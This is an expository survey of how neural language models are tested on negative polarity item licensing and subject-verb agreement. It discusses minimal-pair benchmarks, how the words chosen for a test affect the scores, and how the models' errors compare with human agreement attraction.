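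## Negative polarity items and their licensors

Where negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "any" and "ever" can be used depends partly on meaning, because the expressions that license them vary and many are not negative in form. *BLiMPPI* gives examples of near-negative adverbs ("She hardly drinks milk anymore"), questions ("Does she ever drink milk?") and conditionals ("If she ever drinks milk again, I will be surprised"). To place "ever" correctly, a model has to know which expressions license it and where in the sentence they must appear.

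### What the licensors have in common

The best-known theory, which the linguist William Ladusaw proposed around 1980, is that NPIs need a downward-entailing context, where replacing a general term with a more specific one cannot make a true sentence false. "Mary didn't write a paper" implies "Mary didn't write a linguistics paper", so the position after "didn't write" is downward entailing, and "Mary didn't write any papers" is grammatical. "Mary wrote a paper" does not imply that she wrote a linguistics paper, and "*Mary wrote any papers" is ungrammatical.

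The theory also explains some licensors that do not look negative. "Every student left" implies "Every tall student left", and "Every student with any sense left" is grammatical. "Some student left" does not imply "Some tall student left", and "*Some student with any sense left" is ungrammatical. "Most" is a counterexample, because "Most students with any sense left" is grammatical even though "Most students left" does not imply "Most tall students left", since the tall ones may be the minority who stayed.

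A rival theory, from the linguist Anastasia Giannakidou, is that NPIs need a non-veridical context, one that does not imply that the statement inside it is true. "Ann doubts that Bill ate some fish" does not imply that Bill ate fish, and "Ann doubts that Bill ate any fish" is grammatical. Questions also fit this theory well, because asking whether something happened does not imply that it did. The word "only" is a counterexample, because "Only Bob ate fish" implies that Bob ate fish, yet "Only Bob ate any fish" is acceptable. Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) review these theories in *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* and conclude that none covers every case.

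NPIs also differ in where they can occur. "Ever" can occur in questions but "either" cannot ("*Does she drink milk either?"). "Any" has a second use, called free choice, that needs no licensor, as in "Any cat hunts mice".

The test is therefore partly semantic. "No students have ever lived here" and "*Some students have ever lived here" have trees of the same shape and differ only in what "no" and "some" mean. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people's judgements about whether a context is downward entailing predicted whether they accepted an NPI there. Structure also matters, because the licensor must c-command the NPI. *BLiMPPI* cites studies in which people's reactions to an unlicensed NPI resembled their reactions to a structural error more than their reactions to a sentence that makes no sense.

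### The flaw in the 2018 contrast

Marvin and Linzen's short NPI test compares "No students have ever lived here" with "*Most students have ever lived here". They scored whole sentences, so the result also depends on how common the two openings are. This table uses invented log probabilities (natural logarithms) to show how that can mislead.

| Word | "No students have ever lived here." | "*Most students have ever lived here." |
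|---|---|---|
| "No" or "Most" | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| "students" | −9.0 | −6.5 |
| "have" | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| "ever" | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| "lived here" and the full stop | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole sentence | −32.0 | −29.5 |

This imaginary model correctly makes "ever" more probable after "No students have" than after "Most students have", by a factor of about 7 (e²). But it makes the opening "Most students have" about 90 times (e^4.5) as probable as "No students have". The ungrammatical sentence is therefore about 12 times (e^2.5) as probable as the grammatical one, which counts as an error on the test. To pass, the model would have to make "ever" more than 90 times as probable after "no" as after "most".

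Removing "ever" from both sentences makes it possible to correct for their openings. If the other words keep their probabilities, the totals become −28.0 and −23.5, so the total for the sentence with "most" is 4.5 higher. Adding "ever" reduces the difference to 2.5, and this reduction of 2 is the effect of the licensor.

Marvin and Linzen's scores show signs of the same problem. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model or a human participant preferred the grammatical sentence.

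| Condition | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: "No/*Most students have ever lived here" | 6 | 40 | 48 | 98 |
| Across a relative clause: "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" / "*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous" | 60 | 41 | 73 | 81 |

A model with no information about licensing should score about 50%. The 5-gram model scored 6%, so the pairs were biased towards the wrong answer. "No" is close enough to "ever" to fall within the model's window, but the full sequences were apparently too rare in the training text. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the model fell back on comparing "no students" with "most students", and that "no students" is less frequent.

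The bias partly reverses when a relative clause separates "no" from "ever". The two words are then too far apart for a 5-gram model to connect, but the model still scored 60%, because sequences such as "that the" and "the chef" are more frequent than "that no" and "no chef". The supertag-trained LSTM scored 73%, which could mean that it learned something about structure or that it benefited from the same common phrases.

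The ordinary LSTM had probably learned more than its 40% score suggests. Marvin and Linzen plotted its probabilities word by word and found that it seemed to distinguish the two sentences at "ever", but by too little to offset the difference between their openings. Its score also changed with the tense, from 35% on sentences with "have ever been" to 45% on sentences with "will ever be". Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that their NPI contrasts were less successful than their agreement contrasts. People's lower score across a relative clause reflects a known tendency to accept an NPI after a misplaced negative word.

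### Four versions of a corpus sentence

Jumelet and Hupkes avoided much of this problem by testing each sentence in four versions. They searched 11.2 million parsed sentences from Google Books for words such as "any", "anything" and "anywhere" within the scope of "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody", and found 112,299. They made the other three versions by removing the negation, replacing "any" with "some", or doing both. "Some" is roughly the opposite of an NPI, because it tends to occur in positive contexts.

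| Version | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bill did not buy any books | grammatical |
| Negation removed | *Bill did buy any books | ungrammatical |
| "Some" for "any" | Bill did not buy some books | acceptable only on some readings |
| Both changes | Bill did buy some books | grammatical |

They tested the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues by measuring the perplexity of the sentence up to and including "any" or "some", and the probability of that word given the words before it.

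By both measures, the LSTM strongly preferred "any" with a negation to "any" without one. But when Jumelet and Hupkes compared only the words before the final "any", the version with the negation still had the lower perplexity in 92.7% of cases. The sentences were originally written with a negation, so removing it usually made them less natural. This bias towards the original sentences helps the model pass, the opposite of the bias in the 2018 contrast.

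Comparing "any" with "some" after the same words avoids this bias. The LSTM strongly preferred "any" when the negation was present, but when it was removed, the model preferred "some" in 83% of sentences by perplexity and 81% by probability, although every sentence had originally contained "any". The overall frequency of the two words cannot explain this reversal.

The LSTM distinguished less clearly between the original and rewritten sentences as the distance between licensor and NPI grew, which may be partly because long examples are rarer in the corpus. In 47.2% of the sentences, the licensor and NPI were only two positions apart, as in "not buy any", and these short dependencies produced most of the overall result.

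Jumelet and Hupkes then tested whether the LSTM's hidden states encode the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence in which it can license an NPI. In "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully", the scope of "n't" ends at "relatives". They trained a simple classifier to label each word as before the scope, the licensor, inside the scope, the NPI or after the scope. The classifier labelled 89.7% of words correctly from the hidden state at each word, but 72.5% from only a combination of standard word vectors, which carry no information about sentence structure. It labelled every word correctly in 56.8% of sentences using the hidden states and in 22.1% using the word vectors.

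The classifier's most common errors were on words after the scope. It labelled 75.2% of these correctly and often treated the rest as if the scope had not ended. It did much better on the first word after the scope, labelling 90.3% correctly. The LSTM's hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about scope, but a classifier cannot show that the LSTM uses this information to predict "any".

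### A licensor in the wrong place

The corpus experiment removes the licensor but never moves it, so a model that accepted "any" whenever a negative word came before it would pass. Detecting that rule requires a "no" that comes before "any" but does not license it, as in the 2018 relative-clause pairs.

*RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* tested how a correctly placed and a misplaced "no" affected two LSTMs, one of which Jumelet and Hupkes also used. The correctly placed "no" lowered the surprisal of both "any" and "ever", but so did the misplaced one, significantly for both words in both networks. The networks had learned either a false link between the two positions or that an NPI can follow any negative word.

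Wilcox and colleagues report that the misplaced "no" had helped LSTMs in these early tests at least as much as the correctly placed one. They tested models that also received information about sentence structure in training, using 27 items with "ever" and the same items with "any". This extra training strengthened the link between the NPI and a correctly placed "no" but did not fully remove the influence of the misplaced one.

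The four NPI suites in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* turned this design into a pass-or-fail test:

- A: No managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
- B: *The managers that respected no guard have had any luck.
- C: *The managers that respected the guard have had any luck.
- D: No managers that respected no guard have had any luck.

A model passes an item if "any" is more probable in A than in C, in D than in B, and in A than in B. The first two comparisons check that a correctly placed "no" makes "any" more probable, whether or not the relative clause also contains "no". The third compares the two positions of "no". A model that accepted "any" after every earlier "no" would rank A above B only by chance, so it would fail the third comparison about half the time. Four probabilities can fall in 24 orders, five of which satisfy all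 three conditions, so guessing would pass about 21% of items. These suites belong to the same group as the reflexive ones, on which most networks did poorly.

On BLiMP's seven NPI sets, GPT-2 scored 78.9%, the LSTM 51.7% and people 88.1%. The LSTM was close to chance, though it did much better on subject-verb agreement.

### Do models group the licensors together?

Most of these tests use "no" or "not". In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) built a corpus with nine kinds of licensing context and used five methods to test BERT on NPIs. One method hid the licensor and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to a licensing and a non-licensing word in its place. BERT had learned a good deal about NPIs, but its success varied widely from method to method. They concluded that researchers need several methods to measure a model's grammatical knowledge.

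A model could also reach high accuracy by memorising which words tend to occur near "ever". To test whether LSTMs learn something more general, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues trained five with the same settings and Wikipedia text as Gulordava and colleagues' network. They took pairs from the 2019 corpus, such as "Only the boys had ever" and "*Even the boys had ever", and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden state just before the NPI whether the context was downward entailing. The classifier was 97% accurate when its training data included all nine kinds of context.

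They then trained the classifier on all but one kind of context and tested it on the kind left out. If the LSTM represented each licensor separately, the classifier should fail. To rule out that the LSTM was only marking places where an NPI might come next, they repeated the test with LSTMs trained on text with every NPI sentence removed. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Kind of context left out | Example of the contrast | LSTMs trained on all the text | LSTMs trained without NPIs |
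|---|---|---|---|
| Negative determiner | No/*Some teacher says | 97 | 94 |
| "Only" | Only/*Even the boys | 94 | 95 |
| Adverb | A lady rarely/*sometimes | 93 | 88 |
| Embedded question | The patients wonder whether/*say that | 93 | 89 |
| Negated verb | The dancer was not/*really saying | 91 | 86 |
| Conditional | If/*While the dancers see | 81 | 89 |
| Simple question | Did the boy/*The boy did | 80 | 78 |
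| Quantifier | Every/*Some senator who had | 78 | 77 |
| Superlative | the oldest/*old dish that | 66 | 57 |

The classifier worked well on five kinds of context absent from its training data, so the LSTMs represent those contexts in similar ways. It did worst on superlatives, where its score fell close to chance when the LSTMs were trained on text without NPIs. For most other contexts, removing NPIs made little difference, so the LSTMs had learned the common property mainly from other evidence.

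In the last experiment, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues removed NPIs from only one kind of context in the training text. The LSTMs could still predict NPIs there, which they could not have learned from seeing NPIs in that context. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, which treats each licensing context as a separate task, reached a compatible result. It found, according to their summary, that models learning one context make efficient use of what they have learned from related ones.

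These findings concern the meaning of licensors, not their position, because each pair replaces the licensor with a word that does not license NPIs. The network that accepted a misplaced "no" in 2018 had the same architecture and training text, so an LSTM can group many licensors together and still accept one in the wrong position.

### NPIs in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* replaced templates with natural sentences, as MultiBLiMP did for agreement. A program finds an NPI and its licensor in a treebank or a specialised collection, then deletes the licensor or replaces it with another word. For example, "I had hardly ever spoken to him before" becomes "*I had easily ever spoken to him before". The benchmark has 12,866 pairs.

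Large models now handle English NPIs well in this kind of test. All 12 multilingual models scored above 98% on the 212 English pairs, compared with 62.3% for a 5-gram model. Across all 33 languages, the multilingual models averaged 92.0%, and the best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 97.9%. These pairs test whether models detect a missing licensor, but not whether they detect a misplaced one.

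In every model tested, accuracy fell as more words separated the NPI from its licensor, although the effect was smaller in larger models. In the 2016 experiment on verb agreement, by contrast, distance alone had little effect. The neural models also did worse on pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong, averaging 87.7% on them and 94.5% on the rest. That gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest.

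In many languages, words meaning "nobody" or "nothing" require a negated verb, as in Polish "Nikt nie przyszedł" ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not came"). *BLiMPPI* includes these words because some linguists class them as NPIs. These words should be easier to learn than English NPIs, since they occur almost only with negation. The 5-gram models scored 3.9 points higher on such languages, but the multilingual models averaged only 0.3 points higher.

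An earlier proposal that *BLiMPPI* tested is that models learn an NPI more easily if it occurs in fewer kinds of context. The researchers measured this variety as an entropy:

H = −Σ pₑ log₂ pₑ

Here pₑ is the share of the NPI's occurrences in context e. An NPI that occurs only with negation has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between negation and questions has an entropy of 1. Higher entropy was associated with significantly lower accuracy in the larger Goldfish model and the largest Gemma model, but in none of the other multilingual models. The evidence for the proposal is therefore weak.

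Pairs made from natural sentences can also be flawed. An English speaker checked 30 pairs and found that 9 lacked the intended contrast. The sample deliberately included the pairs on which models were most confident, whether right or wrong, so it may not represent the whole set. One cause of the flaws was free-choice "any", which needs no licensor, as in "She talks to anyone". The researchers removed "anyone" from the English pairs and corrected a rule that had produced errors such as "*with saying anything".

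### Models that never saw an NPI

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct way to check an NPI test. They wanted to know whether influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, identify the relevant examples. To do this, they trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without sentences containing NPIs. A valid NPI test should distinguish the two models in each pair. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent on BLiMP's NPI sets and on 100 English pairs from *BLiMPPI*.

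| Training text (tokens) | BLiMP, full text | BLiMP, no NPIs | *BLiMPPI* pairs, full text | *BLiMPPI* pairs, no NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 39.0 | 51.5 | 34 | 18 |
| 130 million | 47.3 | 63.0 | 41 | 26 |
| 1.3 billion | 64.1 | 66.5 | 73 | 46 |
| 5.6 billion | 72.2 | 71.9 | 86 | 54 |

Models trained without any NPIs did as well as the others or better on BLiMP. Two of the seven sets replace an ordinary adverb with "ever", as in "Many skateboards also/*ever roll". A model trained without "ever" gives it a low probability everywhere, so it gets these pairs right without having learned anything about licensing. A third set compares "Only Peter ever comes here" with "*Even Peter ever comes here". The models' vocabulary splits "only" into two pieces and keeps "even" whole, which puts the grammatical sentence at a disadvantage. All seven sets use "ever" as the NPI, so BLiMP's NPI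 average reflects both what a model has learned about licensing and how often "ever" appeared in its training data.

On the *BLiMPPI* pairs, the full-text model was 32 points ahead of the model trained without NPIs at the largest size, so models learn these NPIs mostly from sentences that contain them. The small models scored below chance, probably because deleting "not" shortens the ungrammatical sentence, which tends to raise its total probability. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided the log probability by the number of tokens, the largest full-text model scored 99%, but the model trained without NPIs still scored 91%. That correction goes too far, because it favors the grammatical sentence just for containing the extra word, so the gap between the two models is more informative than either score.

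The influence estimates also give some evidence of how general the models' knowledge is. For each pair that only the full-text model got right, the most consistent method picked out the ten sentences that most favoured the grammatical version. About half of these sentences contained an NPI. In the largest model, 79% of those with an NPI had the same one as the test pair, and 17% had a different one. The model seems to have learned "anymore" largely from sentences with "anymore", and partly from sentences with other NPIs.

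## How scores depend on the words chosen for the test

Marvin and Linzen's ordinary LSTM was right on 94% of the simple agreement pairs, such as "The author laughs/*laugh". It got every pair with "is" or "are" right, but only 60% of those with "swims". The sentences have the same structure, so a network that had learned a fully general rule of agreement should do equally well on both. Four of the seven predicates in these templates use "is" or "are" ("is tall", "are old"), so a list with more verbs like "swims" would have lowered the network's average.

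Marvin and Linzen suspected that word frequency was the cause. The network may have learned less reliably whether a rare verb form is singular or plural, or its probabilities for unlikely words may be less dependable in general. They corrected the scores for how common each word is, but this did not significantly improve the results. They also argued that a model that has learned grammar adequately should not need such a correction.

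### Any verb, or only the likely ones

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that a score like 94% mixes two questions. The first is whether a model can give any verb the right form in a given construction (systematicity), and the second is whether the verbs it would probably produce there have the right form (likely behaviour). A score based on a few verbs chosen by a researcher measures neither.

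Their example uses "The keys to the cabinet is/are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet exist/exists on the table", and supposes that "be" and "exist" are the only verbs in English. The individual probabilities below are invented to fit the example.

| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | "are", 0.60 | "is", 0.05 | the correct form |
| exist | "exist", 0.10 | "exists", 0.25 | the wrong form |

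Let c be the beginning of the sentence, ℓ a verb, and ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ its correct and wrong forms. The standard score uses one-prefix scoring, so an item counts as

1 if P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c), otherwise 0

If the test includes only "be", the model scores 1.0. The equally weighted score (EW) averages this result over a large set of verbs, L:

EW = (number of verbs in L for which P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c)) / (number of verbs in L)

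The model is right on one verb out of two, so its EW score is 0.5. The model-weighted score (MW) is the share of probability that falls on correct forms:

MW = Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)]

Both sums run over all the verbs in L. Here MW is (0.60 + 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.7, the chance that a verb drawn from the model's predictions has the right form.

Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 verbs from two English corpora and an online list. They inserted these into the agreement templates of Marvin and Linzen and of BLiMP, and tested GPT-2, two versions of BERT, and the related model RoBERTa. They kept a verb only if both its forms were single entries in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs, depending on the model. The filter probably removed many of the rarest verbs, so even the EW scores may be too high. The table gives results in percent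 for GPT-2 and for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters.

| Condition | GPT-2 standard | GPT-2 EW | GPT-2 MW | BERT standard | BERT EW | BERT MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 86 | 90 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| In a sentential complement | 89 | 65 | 96 | 89 | 67 | 92 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 | 93 | 83 | 91 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97 | 77 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 87 |
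| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 | 91 | 88 | 91 |
| In an object relative clause | 98 | 88 | 91 | 97 | 95 | 93 |
| BLiMP agreement sets | 91 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 73 | 81 |

GPT-2's score falls by 10 to 24 points when the test uses many verbs and counts them equally. In sentential complements ("The bankers knew the officer smiles"), it drops from 89% to 65%, while the MW score is 96%. These figures are compatible, because GPT-2 can do well on verbs to which it assigns high probability and fail on many others. The gap between 96% and 65% has no exact meaning, though, because the MW score is a share of probability and the other two scores are shares of correct choices.

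Accuracy falls further on verbs to which a model assigns low probability. For agreement across object relative clauses, BERT's EW score was above 94% for verbs in the top 90% of its probability distribution and below 80% for those in the bottom 0.001%. Its MW score rose from 91% to 97% when the researchers counted only the top 60% of the distribution. Text generators often exclude the least probable words in a similar way, so their text should contain fewer agreement errors than the full distribution implies.

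The standard score can also be too low. For the gap in "The senators that the skater … are young", the template supplies "like", "hate" and "love". BERT wrongly gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", so it was right on two of the three verbs. But the verbs BERT gave the highest probability were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it was right on all four. For example, "meets" had a probability of 0.20 and "meet" 0.048.

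### When the verb could be a noun

Testing many verbs introduces a problem that the short lists mostly avoid, because many English verbs are also nouns. "The officer" can continue as "The officer experiences joy" or as "The officer experience is overwhelming". A model that predicts each word only from the words before it may therefore give "experience" a high probability without making an agreement error. Newman and colleagues mention this as a possible confound for GPT-2. The problem disappears when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, but GPT-2's EW score was still 20 points below its standard score across prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses.

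The sentential complements have a worse version of the flaw, which can affect BERT too. "The bankers knew the officer experience" is grammatical if "the officer experience" is the object of "knew", and the full stop does not rule out that reading. This may be why all four models had lower EW scores in this condition, from 60% to 67%, than in any other Marvin and Linzen condition.

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested the ambiguity directly in *Does BERT really agree?* BERT did badly on meaningless sentences with a sentential complement, but succeeded when they added "that" before the complement or restricted which verbs could introduce it.

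### Agreement when the words make no sense

Lasri and colleagues also tested whether BERT's success depends on familiar combinations of words. They took nine of Marvin and Linzen's templates and tested three kinds of sentence for each: the original items, sentences with the same pattern from the Wikipedia text BERT was trained on, and 10,000 nonce sentences with random words in every position. The nonce sentences had equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and any noun between the subject and verb had the opposite number from the subject.

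BERT did nearly as well on the nonce sentences as on the others when no attractor came between subject and verb, but its accuracy fell close to chance when one did. Goldberg had reported 80% to 83% for BERT on the English nonce sentences from 2018, but most of those contain no attractor. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on the equally sensible template sentences, which suggests that it had memorized some word sequences from training.

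To find out which words mattered, the researchers replaced the words in the Wikipedia sentences one position at a time. Replacing the subject or the attractor had little effect. The largest drops in score came from replacing the verb or the words just before it, including the verb of a relative clause, which has no bearing on the main verb's number. BERT's handling of attractors therefore depends partly on which words are near the verb.

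The results for nonce sentences may exaggerate this weakness. Choosing replacement words only by part of speech produces many ungrammatical sentences, as Arps and colleagues found for the 2018 method. Two of the nine random examples in the paper's appendix contain agreement errors. One is "The decrees the cage examine happen", where "examine" should be "examines". The other lists "flows" instead of "flow" as the correct verb after "The bombings that the tune picks". If such errors are common in the full set, BERT's true accuracy is higher than reported.

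### Verb frequency

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) report in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* that a verb's frequency affects scores in two separate ways. They trained their own BERT models on Wikipedia so that they would know how often each word occurred in the training data. They tested the models on ordinary sentences and on 7.5 million nonce sentences, made from every combination of 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames.

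BERT had learned more than a list of noun-verb combinations. On nonce sentences, its error rate was 15.6% for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 17.6% for pairs that had not. A program that only looked up memorised pairs would be wrong half the time on pairs it had not seen.

The relative frequency of the two competing verb forms mattered much more. "Combat", for example, is also a common noun and occurs 102 times as often as "combats". BERT's error rate on the nonce sentences was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one.

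Verb forms that are common overall are usually also common relative to their competitors, so Wei and colleagues changed BERT's training text to separate the effects of absolute and relative frequency. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put back a controlled number. In one series, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times, and BERT made steadily fewer errors as the verbs became more frequent. In the second series, they kept one form's frequency constant and varied the other's. BERT made more errors on the form with constant frequency as the competing form became more common.

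They then trained classifiers to read the number of the subject and of the verb from BERT's internal values. For rare verbs, most agreement errors came from failures to identify one or the other, which supports Marvin and Linzen's first explanation. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples of a verb to learn its number. When one form of a verb was more common than the other, BERT tended to choose the more common form, even though the classifier could read a form's number equally well however common the competing form was. This may partly explain the problem with "swims", since "swim" is also an infinitive and a noun.

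### Noun frequency

Scores also depend on the choice of noun, but noun frequency does not explain the differences. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of nouns for people and animals in ten of the agreement and reflexive templates. For each noun and template, they sampled 500 sentences, scored them with GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL, and measured how strongly each model preferred the grammatical versions.

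Nouns that scored high in one template tended to score high in others, especially among the four reflexive templates. Nouns that scored high with one model also tended to score high with others, with a significant positive correlation in 24 of 30 comparisons. Some property of ordinary text must therefore make certain nouns easier than others. But a noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation, even though the most common nouns were over 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

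This differs from the results for verbs because the noun and the verb play different parts in a minimal pair. In "The zombie walks/*walk", the noun is the same in both sentences, so its own probability cancels out. The test compares the verb forms, so any difference in their frequency directly affects the score.

Yu and colleagues also added invented words to GPT-2 and BERT, either a singular "wug" or a plural "wuz", and trained each model further on only five sentences containing the word. After training on sentences like "The wug is tall" or "The wug hurt himself", the models handled the new word about as well as real nouns overall, though less well in agreement across relative clauses. If five sentences are nearly enough, nouns that occur thousands of times should all be easy, but they aren't. Yu and colleagues call this a paradox and don't resolve it. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation,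 because it should harm rare nouns most.

### Rare words in larger models

Two studies from 2026 disagree on how much rare words lower agreement scores. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted existing test items by the average frequency of their content words. The largest GPT-2 was right on 96% of agreement items with common words, 90% of those with mid-frequency words and 71% of those with rare words. When they gave the model access to stored examples from its training text, its accuracy on rare words rose to 83%, which narrowed the gap.

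In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets in three versions, one each with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. The very rare words occur fewer than 0.2 times per million words. Across seven models from four families, overall accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

Accuracy on agreement across a relative clause even rose with rarer words, by 9 points from 65.5%. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead the model. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has/*have", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" draws the model to the wrong verb. In "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has/*have", the sequence "zombis have" is unfamiliar and doesn't have this effect. The tested words "has" and "have" are common in both sentences, so the disadvantage that Wei and colleagues found for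 rare verb forms doesn't arise.

Accuracy fell most clearly in sets that require a fact about a particular word. On matching a reflexive's gender to its antecedent, it fell by 7.5 points from 97.4%, because the task requires knowing, for instance, that a "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) is female. Some of these losses are due to the test itself. Three English speakers judged a sample of the pairs, and in the sets where models had declined, the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with very rare ones.

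The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. White and Arase kept each construction fixed and changed the words, whereas Liu and Kim sorted existing sentences, so their rare-word items may also differ in construction. Liu and Kim also used a much older and smaller model than most of those in *FreqBLiMP*.

### Too few sentence structures

Even with a larger vocabulary, all the sentences from one template have essentially the same structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) criticize templates for this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. In four of BLiMP's six subject-verb agreement sets, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other two, the subject is always the first noun, so a model could pass by making the verb agree with the first noun.

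Simple rules that use only the order, length or spelling of words can score well on these tests. With one rule written for each set, they averaged 84.35% on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro, a similar benchmark with 23 sets and a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. In Zorro's test of agreement across a prepositional phrase, the subject is always the second word, so a rule that checks whether that word ends in "s" scores 98.4%.

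The criticism applies unevenly to the three dependencies. The rules scored at least 97% on all seven of BLiMP's NPI sets. Sindlinger and colleagues' models did about as well on those sets without NPIs in their training text as with them. On two reflexive sets, choosing the shorter sentence gives a perfect score. But on the six agreement sets, the rules scored only between 50% and 74%. The researchers did not run the first-noun rule on the two sets with attractors.

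People who knew the answers wrote these rules and could write a different one for every set. A language model isn't given the answers and applies the same probabilities to every set. A high score for a rule therefore shows that a set cannot distinguish knowledge of structure from use of a shortcut, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that models use these particular rules. Their other baseline, a pair of 5-gram models, did not have the rule writers' advantages. They trained one on words and the other on part-of-speech labels, using the same speech to children that BabyBERTa, a small transformer, was trained on. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's sets.

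They recommend a collection of sentences from linguistics publications instead. It covers 519 sentence types, each with eight plausible sentences that share a structure but use different words. Within a type, people's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554, so changing the words affected the models more than it affected people. However, the collection is smaller than BLiMP and does not label its sentences by grammatical phenomenon.

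Newer benchmarks in other languages avoid templates in different ways. *BLiMP-RO* has about ten handwritten pairs per construction. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, alters real sentences from several kinds of text, as Jumelet and colleagues did with treebanks. Real sentences vary much more in structure and vocabulary, but a model may have seen them in training, which seems to have helped BERT on the Wikipedia sentences of Lasri and colleagues. *RuBLiMP* therefore excludes pairs that a detection method flagged as probable training text.

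## How models' errors compare with people's

Marvin and Linzen took most of their constructions from psychology experiments on the grammatical mistakes that people make. When a model scores below 100% on such sentences, people may or may not make the same mistakes. Researchers need human scores on the same material to find out, and those scores vary a good deal with how they are collected.

### Attraction errors in speech and reading

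In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) studied errors such as "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low". They played recorded sentence beginnings to 40 students, who had to repeat each one quickly and finish the sentence however they liked. Each student heard 32 test beginnings mixed with 56 simple ones. The table shows the 63 agreement errors by type of beginning, with 320 responses for each type.

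| Subject | Other noun | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Plural | The key to the cabinets | 50 |
| Singular | Singular | The key to the cabinet | 2 |
| Plural | Singular | The keys to the cabinet | 7 |
| Plural | Plural | The keys to the cabinets | 4 |

Plural nouns near the verb cause more agreement errors than singular ones, so speakers aren't simply mistaking the nearest noun for the subject. Later studies found the same asymmetry. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) reports that, on average, speakers wrongly used a plural verb after 13% of sentence beginnings with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. They made errors after 3% of beginnings with a plural subject followed by a singular noun.

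Half of Bock and Miller's sentence beginnings had two to four extra words, as in "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". When a plural noun followed a singular subject, students made 25 agreement errors with the short beginnings and 25 with the long ones, although they failed to repeat long beginnings correctly almost three times as often as short ones. Like the LSTM in the 2016 experiment, people had more trouble with interference from another noun than with distance.

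Attraction affects human readers too. Wagers and colleagues had 30 people read sentences by pressing the space bar to reveal one word at a time, without telling them that some sentences contained errors. The table gives the average reading time for the word after the verb.

| Beginning | "waves" (correct) | "wave" (wrong) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who the runner … | 337 ms | 399 ms | 62 ms |
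| The drivers who the runner … | 331 ms | 341 ms | 10 ms (not significant) |

Readers slowed down at the error after "driver" but hardly at all after "drivers", even though "drivers" comes before the subject rather than between the subject and its verb. In a second experiment with the same sentences, the plural noun reduced the slowdown but did not remove it.

The plural noun had no significant effect when the verb was correct. If "drivers" had distorted readers' memory of the subject, the correct verb "waves" should sometimes have seemed wrong. Wagers and colleagues therefore argue that readers represent the subject correctly but, on reaching a plural verb, search their memory for a matching noun and sometimes retrieve the wrong one. Psychologists still disagree about this, and *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* describes a rival account in which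 readers represent a phrase like "The editor of the magazines" as neither fully singular nor fully plural. Any claim that a model makes errors "as people do" has to allow for this uncertainty about why people make them.

Negative polarity items cause a similar illusion. Readers can briefly accept an unlicensed word when a suitable licensor appears in the wrong place, as "no" does in "*The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous". Xiang, Dillon and Phillips (2009) studied such effects in *Illusory licensing effects across dependency types* by recording the brain's electrical activity. The same illusion probably explains people's lower score on Marvin and Linzen's 2018 NPI pairs with a misplaced "no".

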